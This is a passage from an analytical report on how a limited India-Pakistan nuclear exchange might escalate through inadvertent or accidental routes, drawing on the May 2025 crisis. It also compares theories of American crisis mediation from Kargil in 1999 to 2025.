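Each premise would need something fairly specific to be true at the time of the first explosion:

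- **Both prefer to stop:** Neither army believes it has already lost the country, and India's aims are small enough for Pakistan to survive them.
- **Each believes this of the other:** Both have enough well-hidden weapons that neither gains much by firing first, and neither sees the other preparing a larger strike.
- **Small use looks small:** The weapon hits troops away from any city, no other missiles are in the air, and both governments have the same stopping line in mind.
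- **Command survives:** No weapon has hit New Delhi, Islamabad or Rawalpindi, the people who answer the telephone can commit those who control the weapons, and each side can check who is calling.
- **Leaders can stop:** Each government has a believable success to announce, and India's prime minister can order less than the promised massive reply and stay in office.

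## How an exchange could grow without a decision to widen it

India and Pakistan could fail to stop a nuclear war even if both governments wanted to. While the leaders bargained, their forces would keep bombing air bases, moving missile launchers and attacking radars, and either side could mistake the other's actions for the start of a larger nuclear attack.

*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 Indian and Pakistani experts, retired officers and former diplomats about the four days of fighting. It uses three categories of escalation from *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Threats can deter only deliberate escalation, in which a government knowingly crosses a line in the hope of gaining something. In inadvertent escalation, a government does what it meant to do but does not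 expect the enemy to see a line crossed. In accidental escalation, something happens that nobody ordered, such as a malfunction or a strike on the wrong target.

NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia included a small case of inadvertent escalation. Planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles to strike an air-defence site because the missiles suited the job. Serb leaders, who had not faced cruise missiles earlier in the war, saw their use as a major escalation.

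The American political scientist Barry Posen applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982). He worried that on NATO's northern flank, a navy hunting ordinary Soviet submarines might also sink some that carried nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders would then see their nuclear force shrinking and could not be sure whether NATO intended it. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), he said such pressure naturally accompanies conventional war, and he doubted that smaller nuclear powers could easily reach a stable balance.

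### Conventional strikes near nuclear forces

India and Pakistan came closest to Posen's problem on the night of 9–10 May 2025. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, lists eleven sites that India says it attacked: seven air bases, three radar sites, and a base at Murid linked to drones. Commercial satellite images confirmed attacks on most of the air bases but not on Rafiqui or the radar sites.

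The most sensitive was Nur Khan in Rawalpindi. It shares a large military compound with the Strategic Plans Division, although the division's offices are more than a kilometre from the base. The explosions woke people in Islamabad. Retired Indian officers told McClafferty that India had not aimed at nuclear facilities, but one of them said the closeness was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan.

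McClafferty considers this strike the greatest risk of inadvertent escalation in the crisis, because Pakistan could have read it as a threat to destroy its nuclear command. Clary thinks India stayed well short of attacking nuclear forces and that one cannot tell from public evidence how Pakistan understood the strike. Indian media reported intercepted messages in which Pakistanis worried about attacks on their command systems. If India kept up this kind of campaign after a first nuclear explosion, the officers in that headquarters would have much more reason to think they were next.

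There is very little evidence for a rumour that India also hit a nuclear store in the Kirana Hills, near the Sargodha air base. The rumour rests on false reports of radiation and unclear videos, at least one of them from another conflict. The Indian Air Force denied any such strike. *Threat of nuclear war brought India and Pakistan back from the brink* (Marshall, 2025) quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency as saying that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation. The absence of a leak does not rule out a strike that missed the store, but nobody has produced good evidence of one.

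India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these sites every January. The agreement was made before either country had openly tested weapons. Its definition of a nuclear installation covers reactors, fuel plants and stores of radioactive material, but does not mention command posts or air bases with nuclear missions.

Air bases are hard to keep out of a war because the same aircraft may fly both conventional and nuclear missions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Photo Depicts Potential Nuclear Mission for Pakistan’s JF-17 Aircraft* identifies a missile on a JF-17, one of Pakistan's standard fighters, as the Ra'ad, a nuclear cruise missile. If the JF-17 has a nuclear role, an Indian strike on parked fighters might also reduce Pakistan's nuclear force.

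Attacks on air defences have a similar effect. On 8 and 9 May India struck Pakistani radars, which made the skies safer for Indian aircraft but left Pakistan less able to detect later attacks. India described the first strikes as a reply "in the same domain, with the same intensity" to Pakistani drones. Pakistan had publicly denied sending any drones, so its public saw the strikes as fresh aggression. Even Pakistanis who believed India might not have thought strikes around Lahore and Karachi, the country's largest cities, were a fair response to drones sent against smaller Indian towns.

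### Missiles that could carry either warhead

A 2021 issue brief by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes a second route, in which a country fires a dual-capable missile with a conventional warhead and the enemy prepares for a nuclear one. This route has become more relevant since May 2025, when India first used cruise missiles against Pakistan and Pakistan first used conventional ballistic missiles against India. Both sides also sent attack drones, and India counted several hundred Pakistani drone attacks by 9 May.

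The most worrying of these weapons is the BrahMos, a fast cruise missile that India developed with Russia. India says it carries only conventional warheads, but Pakistan believes it could carry a nuclear one, according to BusinessWorld. *Crisis by Confusion*, from the Pakistani think tank CISS, argues that its payload of 200 to 300 kg is enough for a compact nuclear warhead. That shows only that a nuclear version is possible, but an air-defence officer could not tell from radar whether an incoming missile's warhead was conventional.

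Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said in July 2025 that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos heading for Nur Khan was nuclear, as NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* reported. He is a politician and was not at a radar screen, but the figure is physically plausible. At its top speed of about 2.8 times the speed of sound, or 0.95 km a second, a BrahMos covers 29 to 43 km in that time. A ground radar cannot detect a low-flying object beyond the horizon, which lies at a distance of about

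4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) km

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres. With the antenna at 20 m and the missile at 15 m, the distance is 34 km. Radar aircraft and stations nearer the border would give a longer warning, but India had been attacking Pakistan's radars for two days.

No government could make a sensible decision in 30 seconds. A government whose weapons would survive the impact could wait, because the explosion would show what kind of warhead had hit.

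Pakistan seems to have had this ambiguity in mind when it chose which missiles to fire. According to *Pakistan’s New Logic of Limited War May Not Keep War Limited* (Faisal, Khan and Saadia, 2026), Pakistan deliberately did not fire its Babur cruise missile, which can carry conventional or nuclear warheads. The Strategic Plans Division holds all the Baburs, so preparing even a conventional one would have looked like preparation for nuclear use. The paper does not name an official who confirmed this reason. Pakistan did fire shorter-range Fatah missiles, which do not belong to the nuclear force.

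Pakistan set up the Army Rocket Force Command after the fighting to remove this constraint. The command has its own crews, stocks and chain of command under army headquarters, and its missiles include the Fatah-IV, a cruise missile with a range of up to 700 km. The separation should help Indian intelligence tell a conventional unit from a nuclear one before launch. It would help much less once a missile is in flight, because the Fatah-IV and the Babur are slow, low-flying cruise missiles that could look alike on radar.

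Faisal and colleagues also warn that missiles that are safer to use are more likely to be used. In Dawn's *The India-Pakistan Doomsday Machine* (2025), the Pakistani historian Ilhan Niaz imagines where this might lead. India strikes dozens of military sites, Pakistan answers with conventionally armed missiles that could have carried nuclear warheads, and Pakistan then tries to destroy India's missiles before India can fire again. The exchange gets out of control although neither government intended an all-out war.

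A launcher can cause alarm without firing. On 27 February 2019 Pakistan's foreign secretary interrupted a briefing for the American, British and French ambassadors to say that India had moved a missile unit closer to the border. Sood notes that India's Prithvi missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, but that the shortest-range version, the Prithvi-I, was by then purely conventional. India had announced this in 2013, but that evidently did not prevent the alarm.

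### Launchers in the field

Moving nuclear weapons out of storage protects them from attack but makes them harder to control. In *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, Feroz Khan (2019) writes that Pakistan's command system must cope with sudden shifts from peace to crisis to war. After a first nuclear explosion, Pakistan would have to make that shift within hours, while Indian aircraft looked for its launchers.

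The pressure to fire weapons before losing them would be strongest for the Nasr, whose launchers must wait near the front, where Indian aircraft or artillery could find them. Pakistan as a whole would have less reason to hurry, because if it lost all 24 of its estimated Nasr warheads, it would still have about 146 others. The argument for firing a threatened launcher would therefore come mainly from officers near the front who had no other way to stop Indian tanks. They could fire only if the National Command Authority had given them the means to do so.

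Dispersal also gives mistakes more opportunities. Suppose that each armed launcher in the field had a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of firing without a proper order. Over ten days, 24 launchers would have a combined chance of

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁴⁰ ≈ 2.4 per cent

The daily figure is invented, and the chance could be far smaller if the warheads have coded locks. It is practically zero when warheads and missiles are stored separately.

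### The missile that India fired by mistake

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a conventional BrahMos missile into Pakistan. It landed near Mian Channu, in Punjab, and killed nobody. According to SIPRI, India said the launch happened during routine maintenance and inspection. India acknowledged the mistake two days later and dismissed three air force officers that August.

Pakistan did not retaliate, which is encouraging, but no crisis was under way at the time. Several of McClafferty's interviewees thought a similar failure during the fighting of May 2025 could have led to uncontrolled escalation. Going two days without an explanation after a nuclear explosion would be disastrous.

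One side can also mistake the other's accident for a deliberate act. CISS reports that Kidwai called the 2022 launch a deliberate test of Pakistan's reactions. If someone with his experience still believed that long afterwards, officers with a minute to interpret the next stray missile would probably think it was deliberate too. The agreements on missile tests and nuclear accidents did not apply, because the BrahMos is a cruise missile and its warhead was conventional.

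### How suspicions could add up

Any one of these events would probably not persuade a government that a full nuclear attack was coming, but several together might. Suppose a Pakistani commander thinks each of three events is three times as likely if India is trying to destroy Pakistan's nuclear force as in an ordinary air campaign. Each event then triples the odds he puts on a disarming attack. The table starts from two invented levels of suspicion, one for a conventional crisis and one for the hours after a first nuclear explosion.

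| What the commander knows | Conventional crisis | After a first nuclear explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 0.5% | 5% |
| India has struck air bases | 1.5% | 14% |
| Missiles are also heading towards the nuclear headquarters | 4% | 32% |
| He has also lost contact with the headquarters | 12% | 59% |

After a nuclear explosion, the same three events that leave the commander fairly calm in a conventional crisis make him think a disarming attack is more likely than not. Under the rule for two distrustful governments, waiting would still be safer unless the probability he assigns to such an attack exceeded the share of India's weapons that would survive a Pakistani strike. That share might be 70 per cent, because India has mobile missiles and a missile submarine.

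The calculation also wrongly treats the three events as independent evidence. An ordinary air campaign could cause all three, so tripling the odds each time exaggerates the danger. A real staff could easily make this mistake, though an officer with time to think would correct it.

### India's temptation to strike first

More frighteningly, Pakistan's suspicion might be correct. In a 2019 article in *International Security*, Clary and another political scientist, Vipin Narang, argued that India was tempted by counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. They reasoned that a massive reply to Pakistan's battlefield weapons and a limited one were both poor options for India, and that destroying most of Pakistan's longer-range weapons first would seem to offer an alternative.

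Clary and Narang drew on what Indian officials had said and what India was building. Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, had written in 2016 that India might find it useful to strike first against a nuclear state that had declared it would certainly use its weapons, if India were sure a launch was imminent. They also pointed to more accurate missiles, missiles with several warheads, better surveillance and missile defences, which together exceed what a country needs just to threaten cities. They did not think India could already disarm Pakistan, but they worried that moving toward that ability would encourage Pakistan to build more weapons, disperse them sooner and fire them earlier.

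The first of two groups of replies concerns India's intentions. Menon was out of office when his book appeared, and India's published policy is still no first use. In 2017 the Indian analyst Abhijnan Rej answered an earlier version of Narang's argument by denying that India was changing that policy. The weapons are also consistent with no first use, since the multiple-warhead Agni-V can reach China and missile defences could protect the leaders who would order a retaliation.

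Other critics, such as the retired general B. S. Nagal, doubt that a disarming strike would work, and some arithmetic supports them. If India found 90 per cent of Pakistan's 170 warheads and destroyed 90 per cent of those it found, 32 would survive. If missile defences stopped half of these, 16 would reach India. They would kill more than four million people at the average of 270,000 deaths per weapon in Toon and colleagues' study of attacks on cities. If India found only half of the warheads and again destroyed 90 per cent of those, 94 would survive the strike.

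These figures make a planned first strike look like a terrible choice in peacetime, but they are less reassuring about a war in which India already expects a nuclear attack. By the same rule that applied to the Pakistani commander, an India able to destroy 81 per cent of Pakistan's weapons would be safer waiting only if it thought the chance of a full attack was below 19 per cent. If India could find half of the warheads, it could destroy 45 per cent of the weapons, and the threshold would be 55 per cent. Better surveillance would therefore make an Indian first strike more tempting on weaker evidence, and Pakistan's generals can work this out too.

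The strikes of May 2025 support both sides a little. India hit fixed bases across much of Pakistan with conventional missiles, which its no-first-use promise does not restrict. But Sargodha's runways showed signs of repair on 11 May, and the American analyst Jeffrey Lewis judged that the damage had not disabled the bases. The strikes showed that India's missiles can reach Pakistan's nuclear bases, but a disarming strike would also have to find mobile launchers, and the campaign gave very little evidence of whether India could do that once Pakistan had moved them.

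### Artificial intelligence

Much less is publicly known about the two forces' use of artificial intelligence (AI) than about their missiles. Faisal and colleagues write that Pakistan now emphasises combining AI with electronic warfare, cyber operations and precision strikes, but they do not describe particular systems. Outsiders know little about how far either country lets software choose targets or advise commanders, and there is no public evidence that either uses it in decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

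AI could give leaders more time to decide if it helped officers sort decoys from missiles sooner or confirm that a stray launch came from a single unit. It could not tell whether a BrahMos carried a nuclear or conventional warhead, because the radar track looks the same either way. It would leave leaders less time if it found mobile launchers faster, since each side would then fear losing its weapons sooner. Sood lists improved surveillance and cyber attacks on nuclear command networks among the technologies that could make deterrence between the two countries more fragile.

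McClafferty describes deepfakes, or fabricated recordings, that circulated in May 2025 and showed Indian officials apologising to Pakistan or Pakistani leaders conceding defeat. Neither government seems to have acted on them. In a nuclear exchange, a fake order or ceasefire offer could take hours to check when the two sides had only minutes.

### What slows escalation down

The historical record is somewhat reassuring. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have begun without political leaders' approval. That finding is about how wars start, though, and an exchange would already be past that point. McClafferty likewise concludes that the escalation of May 2025 was mainly deliberate, and that the risks of accident and misreading were serious but did not lead to escalation.

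Recessed deterrence, which keeps warheads in storage and off their missiles, reduces these dangers most. While Pakistan's warheads are in storage, a commander who mistook a BrahMos for a nuclear strike would have to wait for crews to mount a warhead, and by then everyone would know what the BrahMos had carried. A delay of even a few hours would greatly reduce nearly all the dangers described here.

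But leaders would shorten that delay during a crisis, and may have begun to do so in 2025. American officials became alarmed on 9 May, before the strike on Nur Khan. Clary suggests that they may have detected a change in Pakistan's nuclear readiness, though he also considers the possibility that they saw preparations to launch ordinary ballistic missiles. Sood notes that India's sealed canisters are meant to reduce the time it needs to deploy its missiles.

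Success in 2025 may also have made both sides less careful. Admiral Arun Prakash, a former Indian navy chief, wrote that the fighting had "further expanded the space for conventional operations" below the nuclear threshold, as War on the Rocks reports. Pakistan's government concluded that its response had closed that space. One of McClafferty's interviewees expected the next confrontation to start "from where [India and Pakistan] left it on May 10th". If it did, conventional missiles might be landing near nuclear bases on the first day, and Pakistan would have to decide at once whether to disperse its warheads. India could probably detect some of that movement by satellite, but could not tell from it whether Pakistan was protecting its weapons or preparing to use them.

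## Outside mediation in past crises

In February 2019, India and Pakistan each told the United States that the other was preparing nuclear weapons. According to Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, his staff in the two capitals took a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war.

Misreadings like these could enlarge a nuclear exchange, and American officials have corrected them in most crises since 1998. Whether they could do so in a worse crisis depends partly on why they stepped in before and why India and Pakistan listened.

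### Three theories of the third party

Timothy Crawford's book *Pivotal Deterrence* (2003) is about how a strong state, the "pivot", tries to stop two other states from attacking each other. Knopf (2006), in a review of the book, explains that the pivot needs enough power to change the outcome of a war between them, and that the two rivals must fear each other more than they fear the pivot. If a rival wants the pivot's support before it attacks, the pivot may hold it back by threatening to stay neutral. If a rival would attack as long as the pivot stayed out, the pivot has to threaten to help the other side. A firm promise to either rival would encourage it to fight, so the pivot keeps both guessing.

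Crawford credits Bismarck with using pivotal deterrence to prevent a war between Austria and Russia in the 1870s, and the United States with doing the same for Greece and Turkey in the 1960s. He thinks Britain tried it with France and Germany in July 1914 and failed. He argues that it tends to fail when one of the rivals can find another useful ally. Yusuf and Kirk, who applied his theory to South Asia in 2016, use this point to explain why the United States could not prevent the India-Pakistan war of 1965. Crawford also warns of a "blame game", in which each rival tries to provoke the other into escalating so that the outside power will blame the other side.

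South Asian Voices' *Maintaining Nuclear Peace Through Third Parties Implications for South Asia* notes that Moeed Yusuf built on Crawford's work but gave the two rivals a more active part. In his 2018 book *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments*, written before he joined Pakistan's government, Yusuf calls his theory brokered bargaining, in which India, Pakistan and the United States each try to influence the other two. India and Pakistan pursue their own aims but cannot risk defying the United States completely, because it could turn the crisis against them. The United States puts ending the crisis ahead of its other interests in the region. Yusuf therefore expects India and Pakistan to alternate between raising the risk of war, which gets American attention, and giving way, which wins American support. He expects other strong powers to help the United States and not to use India or Pakistan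 as proxies.

Vipin Narang describes a catalytic posture, in which a state keeps nuclear weapons mainly to bring a friendly great power to its rescue. If a stronger enemy attacks, the state lets this patron see that it is preparing a weapon, so that the patron will press the enemy to stop. The weapons hardly need to be usable in battle, but the patron must notice the preparations, care about them and have some influence over the attacker. Narang thinks Pakistan had a reliable patron in the United States from 1986 to 1991. In *Posturing for Peace* (2010), he argues that Pakistan switched in 1998 to "asymmetric escalation", the threat to use nuclear weapons first against an Indian conventional attack.

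Narang's theory depends on knowing which patrons are reliable. Andrew Coe, a political scientist who reviewed Narang's later book in *ISSF Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17* (McAllister, Coe and colleagues, 2015), found that Narang measured reliability poorly. Narang counts South Africa as having had a reliable patron, although he admits that the chance of American help may have been barely above zero. Coe objected that almost any nuclear state would have a reliable patron by that standard.

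The theories lead to different expectations about a crisis after 1998.

| | Pivotal deterrence (Crawford) | Brokered bargaining (Yusuf) | Catalytic posture (Narang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tries to influence whom | The United States works on both rivals | All three work on one another | The nuclear state works on its patron |
| Main tool | Uncertainty about which side the United States would take | Threats and concessions by the rivals, rewards and punishments from the United States | Visible nuclear preparations |
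| What to expect | Both hold back unless one has another strong ally | Both threaten war, then give way to American pressure | Pakistan stops relying on nuclear alarm once it has no dependable patron |

### Clinton's refusal in 1999

Pakistan went into the Kargil war hoping that outsiders would help it keep the territory it had taken. Yusuf thinks this false expectation was partly why Pakistan launched the operation. In Sood's similar account, the plan assumed that fear of nuclear war would lead the United States to restrain India and that China would give political support.

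On 30 May 1999, a few days after India began air attacks on the intruders, Pakistan's foreign secretary said his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal". Two days later a spokesman said the foreign secretary had not meant nuclear weapons. On 12 June Pakistan's foreign minister, Sartaj Aziz, flew to Delhi by way of Beijing and proposed a ceasefire, followed by a joint review of the Line of Control. The ceasefire would have left Pakistani troops on the heights while the two governments talked. India rejected the proposal and said it would discuss nothing until Pakistan had undone the intrusion.

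India meanwhile sought the support of foreign governments. It kept its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control, partly to keep their goodwill, and shared the intercepted calls between Pakistani generals with them. The Group of Eight industrial powers and the European Union called on Pakistan to respect the Line of Control. China advised a return to prewar positions. The US Congress began to consider a resolution to suspend all loans to Pakistan from international lenders until its troops withdrew. This was a serious threat because Pakistan was already under sanctions for its nuclear tests.

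Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif flew to Washington on 3 July to ask for support. President Bill Clinton refused, blamed Pakistan for ruining the peace process that Sharif and India's prime minister had begun in Lahore that February, and told him to withdraw his troops. In a joint statement on 4 July, Clinton made one small concession, promising to take a personal interest in talks between India and Pakistan once the Line of Control was restored. Pakistan gave way, and the fighting ended on 26 July.

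American officials also worried about nuclear weapons. Bruce Riedel, who worked on Clinton's National Security Council, wrote that US intelligence had picked up signs that Pakistan planned to bring them into the conflict. Narang found the evidence ambiguous. India denied having moved any nuclear weapons, as did Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's army chief. If Pakistan did intend a nuclear signal, it backfired, because Clinton became more determined to end the war and ended it on India's terms.

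Kargil fits Yusuf's theory best. Sharif approached Clinton as a patron, but Clinton acted as a broker who wanted the quickest way out. That was a Pakistani withdrawal, because only Pakistan had troops across the Line of Control. Crawford's theory fits less well, since Clinton succeeded by being clear about what he wanted rather than by keeping Pakistan guessing.

But the outcome was not inevitable. The meeting with Clinton came about six weeks after India's first air attacks. Yusuf writes that India came "perilously close" to expanding the war while Pakistan resisted American pressure. Pakistani officials told him that American friendliness towards India had hardened India's position and led it to abandon a serious private effort to settle the matter directly.

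### Powell, Armitage and the pledge of 2002

When gunmen attacked India's parliament on 13 December 2001, the United States had been at war in Afghanistan for two months and depended on Pakistan for air bases and a supply route. It wanted to prevent a war between India and Pakistan and keep Pakistani troops on the Afghan border. Pakistan often reminded Washington of this and moved some of those troops away when India mobilised.

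US Secretary of State Colin Powell assured Pakistan that India would not attack, and Yusuf and Zeb note that he said so publicly as early as 23 December. In return, he wanted Pakistan to give India something it could present as a success. The United States listed as terrorist organisations the two militant groups that India blamed. On 12 January Musharraf, by then Pakistan's president, banned five groups, including these two, and the next day the authorities detained more than 800 militants. Powell arrived in Pakistan on 16 January. Yusuf reports that India came close to attacking during the crisis, and that American satellite images of Indian forces in battle positions prompted the diplomacy that restrained it.

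The attack on Indian soldiers' families at Kaluchak on 14 May renewed the crisis. Pakistan tested several nuclear-capable missiles, and two of its ambassadors pointed out that it had not ruled out using nuclear weapons first. The United States now put pressure on India as well. The American and other Western governments warned their citizens against travelling to the region and sent diplomats' families home, which caused significant losses to India's economy. American and British officials also staggered their visits, on the theory that neither side would start a war while a senior foreign guest was there.

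Richard Armitage, Powell's deputy, made the most important visit in early June. In Islamabad he got Musharraf to promise to do his utmost to "permanently" stop militants from crossing the Line of Control. He passed the promise on in Delhi and, at India's request, announced it publicly. India did not trust Musharraf's word, but he would find it harder to break a promise to the United States. According to Sood, infiltration and firing across the line had fallen by 90 per cent by late June. India began moving its troops back in October.

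India went along with this despite its long-standing objection to outside mediation. Yusuf and Zeb describe the stand-off as a contest for American support, in which both countries tried to make war look likely. This closely fits brokered bargaining, and Yusuf and Kirk also see it as successful pivotal deterrence. Narang's classification is less helpful here because he says Pakistan gave up its catalytic posture in 1998, yet Pakistan was still using fear of nuclear war to get American help.

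American mediation was not the only reason India and Pakistan avoided war. Vajpayee's national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, said later that Indian leaders had been fairly certain Pakistan would threaten nuclear use if India crossed the border. India had also lost its chance of surprise by the time its army was ready. Yusuf found that the United States did not know about a serious mismatch between India's plans and Pakistan's expectations. The Indian army had planned an all-out offensive that could have crossed Pakistan's nuclear threshold, but Pakistan expected an attack on a different scale.

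### Rice and Mullen after Mumbai

The United States moved faster in 2008. The attack on Mumbai began on 26 November, and by 3 December the secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Mike Mullen, were visiting both capitals. They asked India not to attack and Pakistan to act against Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group responsible. Within days Pakistan detained several of the group's leaders.

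India's government had by then decided to rely on American pressure. It told the United States that it did not plan to attack, although its ministers kept saying publicly that every option remained open. Pakistan's national security adviser, Mahmud Durrani, recalled, however, that his country's leaders put the chance of Indian military action at 50 to 60 per cent.

The Americans had a strong reason to side with India, since six of the dead were US citizens. They also suspected that people linked to Pakistan's main intelligence service might have been involved. Yet they withheld their full backing because they feared it would encourage India to attack. This fits Crawford's theory well, as the United States was discouraging India by leaving its support in doubt. Around the same time, Senator John McCain visited the region and gave Pakistan the impression that India might strike and that the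 United States could not stop it. This served as the matching threat to Pakistan, though it is unclear whether the US government had approved his message. Pakistan replied through Mullen that it would retaliate at once.

China also helped. At American urging, it told Pakistan that it would no longer block UN sanctions on the militants accused of the attack. After a Chinese deputy foreign minister visited Islamabad on 29 December, Pakistan's army chief called for calm. Although China was Pakistan's closest friend, it supported American mediation, as Yusuf expects other powers to do.

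Indian officials later disagreed about why India had not retaliated for the 2008 Mumbai attacks. Sood spoke to people who had been in Delhi at the time, some of whom thought Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons first had deterred India. Others thought India could not hit the leaders of the group responsible without killing civilians, and so preferred to let the Americans press Pakistan. Nobody can cleanly separate these reasons, so the crisis is weaker evidence for mediation than its smooth course suggests.

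### Little brokerage in 2016, then a late rush in 2019

India did not consult the United States before its raid across the Line of Control on the night of 28 September 2016, ten days after militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri. Yusuf and Zeb suggest that India may have feared an American objection, which would have forced it to choose between defying Washington and looking weak at home. After the raid, India assured the United States that it wanted no further escalation, and American officials passed this on to Pakistan. Pakistan denied that the raid had happened, so there was little left to mediate.

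The lack of US criticism of India may have mattered more. In earlier crises the United States had opposed any use of force, but this time it even hinted that India had a right to act. Sood also saw tacit acceptance among Western governments generally.

After the Pulwama bombing of 14 February 2019, several governments expressed sympathy for India in terms that suggested they would understand if it attacked Pakistan. The US national security adviser, John Bolton, reportedly told his Indian counterpart that the United States supported India's right to defend itself. Pakistan's foreign minister could not reach the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, in the days before India bombed Balakot on 26 February. When they did speak, the Americans urged Pakistan not to retaliate. Pakistan sent aircraft across the Line of Control on 27 February without telling Washington first.

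After both sides had used force and Pakistan had captured an Indian pilot, the United States changed course and tried to prevent an Indian missile attack and any move towards nuclear weapons. Apart from the implied threat to leave Pakistan to face India alone, its main tool was information, as Pompeo and Bolton could tell each side what the other was doing and be believed. Pakistan announced the pilot's release on 28 February, and he returned on 1 March.

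Accounts of the missile threat differ. In one, Bolton warned Pakistan to return the pilot by a deadline or India would fire. In another, Pakistan learned of the plan from its own intelligence and alerted the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Ajay Bisaria, then India's high commissioner in Islamabad, said Pakistan gave in because it had credible information about nine missiles. Yusuf and Zeb reply that Pakistan had already made its point and that its army chief suggested the release. Both explanations could be partly right, since a government that wants to end a crisis may find a threat as useful as a mediator.

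Sood suspects that Pompeo somewhat exaggerated how close the two countries came to nuclear war, but he thinks American intervention was critical. The Stimson Center's *Pulwama/Balakot and The Evolving Role of Third Parties in India-Pakistan Crises* treats the crisis as evidence that the United States is playing a smaller role in containing such crises at a lower level of escalation. Both judgements can be right, because American officials did little to prevent the fighting but helped end it.

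### "None of our business", and the calls of May 2025

The Trump administration was even less involved at the start of the next crisis. On 25 April 2025, three days after the attack at Pahalgam, President Donald Trump said India and Pakistan would "get it figured out one way or the other". Saudi Arabia and Iran tried to mediate instead. India struck Pakistan on 7 May, and the following day Vice President JD Vance said the United States would not get involved in a war that was "fundamentally none of our business".

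About a day later, on the evening of 9 May Indian time, Vance called Prime Minister Narendra Modi and warned him of a "dramatic escalation". American intelligence had picked up alarming signs of escalation, and Pakistan was reportedly about to convene its National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use. Despite his warning, the heaviest attacks of the crisis came that night and the next morning, when Pakistan and India hit each other's air bases.

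On 10 May the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke first to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and then to the two foreign ministers. According to Yusuf and Zeb, he told each side that the other would stop if it did. The two directors general of military operations spoke that afternoon, and the ceasefire began at 5 p.m. Trump announced it on social media before either government did.

Within two days, Washington had gone from staying out to seeking an immediate ceasefire. Rubio's message gave each government a believable assurance, which it could not easily get from its enemy, that stopping would not look like surrender or invite another attack. What else the Americans offered or threatened is disputed.

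### Who ended the fighting

Trump's account has become more dramatic with time. In May 2025 he said that trade incentives had persuaded the two governments. By October 2026 he was saying that he had threatened 250 per cent tariffs (Free Press Journal, *'250% Tariffs Or No Trade'*, 2026). He repeated the tariff claim in early December (Deccan Chronicle, *Trump Claims Again That Threat of Tariffs Stopped India-Pak Conflict*, 2026).

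Trump also says that he prevented a nuclear war. *Trump Claims He Averted Nuclear War Between India and Pakistan* (2026) reports that he told journalists in July 2026 that the war was "a week into it" and "going to go nuclear". He added that Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, had praised him for saving 30 to 50 million lives. The fighting lasted four days, and even 30 million deaths is more than Toon and colleagues expect if a hundred weapons hit cities.

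India denies that anyone mediated. It says that Pakistan's military asked for the ceasefire after the Indian strikes and that the two armies arranged it directly. But PBS News' *India disputes Trump's claim that U.S. trade incentives led to ceasefire* (2025) quotes an Indian foreign ministry spokesman who said that top leaders in Delhi and Washington had been in touch during the fighting but had not discussed trade. Pakistan thanked Trump within hours, and the US State Department called the ceasefire American-brokered.

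Much of this disagreement is about words. The two military operations chiefs made the formal arrangement, as India says, after American officials had carried messages, as the State Department says. India is uncomfortable with the word "mediation" because it insists on settling its disputes with Pakistan directly and fears that admitting to any mediation would invite outsiders into the Kashmir question.

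It is harder to tell whether the fighting would have stopped without the calls. Yusuf and Zeb think the abrupt halt is evidence of American influence, especially on India, which did not feel it had achieved its aims. They also write that India seems to have sought American support as Pakistan began its response, which contradicts India's public account. But by then each country had hit the other and could claim victory, as in 2019. The calls probably brought the ceasefire forward by hours or days, which mattered because each night's attacks were larger than the last. The evidence does not support the claim that the war would otherwise have escalated to nuclear use.

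Sood agrees with Yusuf and Zeb that there was little nuclear signalling in 2025, as in the earlier crises. The main exception was the planned meeting of the National Command Authority. Yusuf and Zeb write that Sharif called the meeting and then cancelled it at the height of the American diplomacy, and Pakistan's defence minister said on 10 May that no meeting had taken place. The agreement carries some weight because the authors come from opposite sides, but they would not have seen all the intelligence that alarmed Washington.

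The small amount of signalling also suggests that it takes little to alarm the Americans. A notice of a meeting may have helped to bring in the vice president in 2025, and private warnings brought in Pompeo in 2019. Mild signals are safer than moving warheads, but if both governments come to believe that such signals always work, they may need stronger ones when Washington stops reacting.

### Whether the prospect of rescue makes both sides bolder

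Economists use "moral hazard" for the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the cost. Yusuf applies this idea to outside mediation. If India and Pakistan expect the United States to stop any war in time, each has less reason to avoid starting a crisis. He finds evidence of this in both countries. Pakistan expected help at Kargil, and in 2001–02 India assumed that the United States would support it, would not allow a wider war and could prevent Pakistan from using nuclear weapons.

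The American ambiguity that Crawford recommends can fail if India or Pakistan overestimates its chance of American support. Suppose India would attack only if it put its chance of American support above 60 per cent, and Pakistan would risk a provocation only if it put its chance of American protection above 50 per cent. If both believed the odds were 55 to 45 in India's favour, neither would act. But if India put its chance at 65 per cent and Pakistan put its own at 55 per cent, both would act. Those estimates add up to 120 per cent, so at least one government would be too hopeful.

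Even so, mediation could make the region safer overall. Suppose that four crises would occur over some period without it, each with a 5 per cent chance of turning into a major war. The chance of at least one such war would be

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5 per cent

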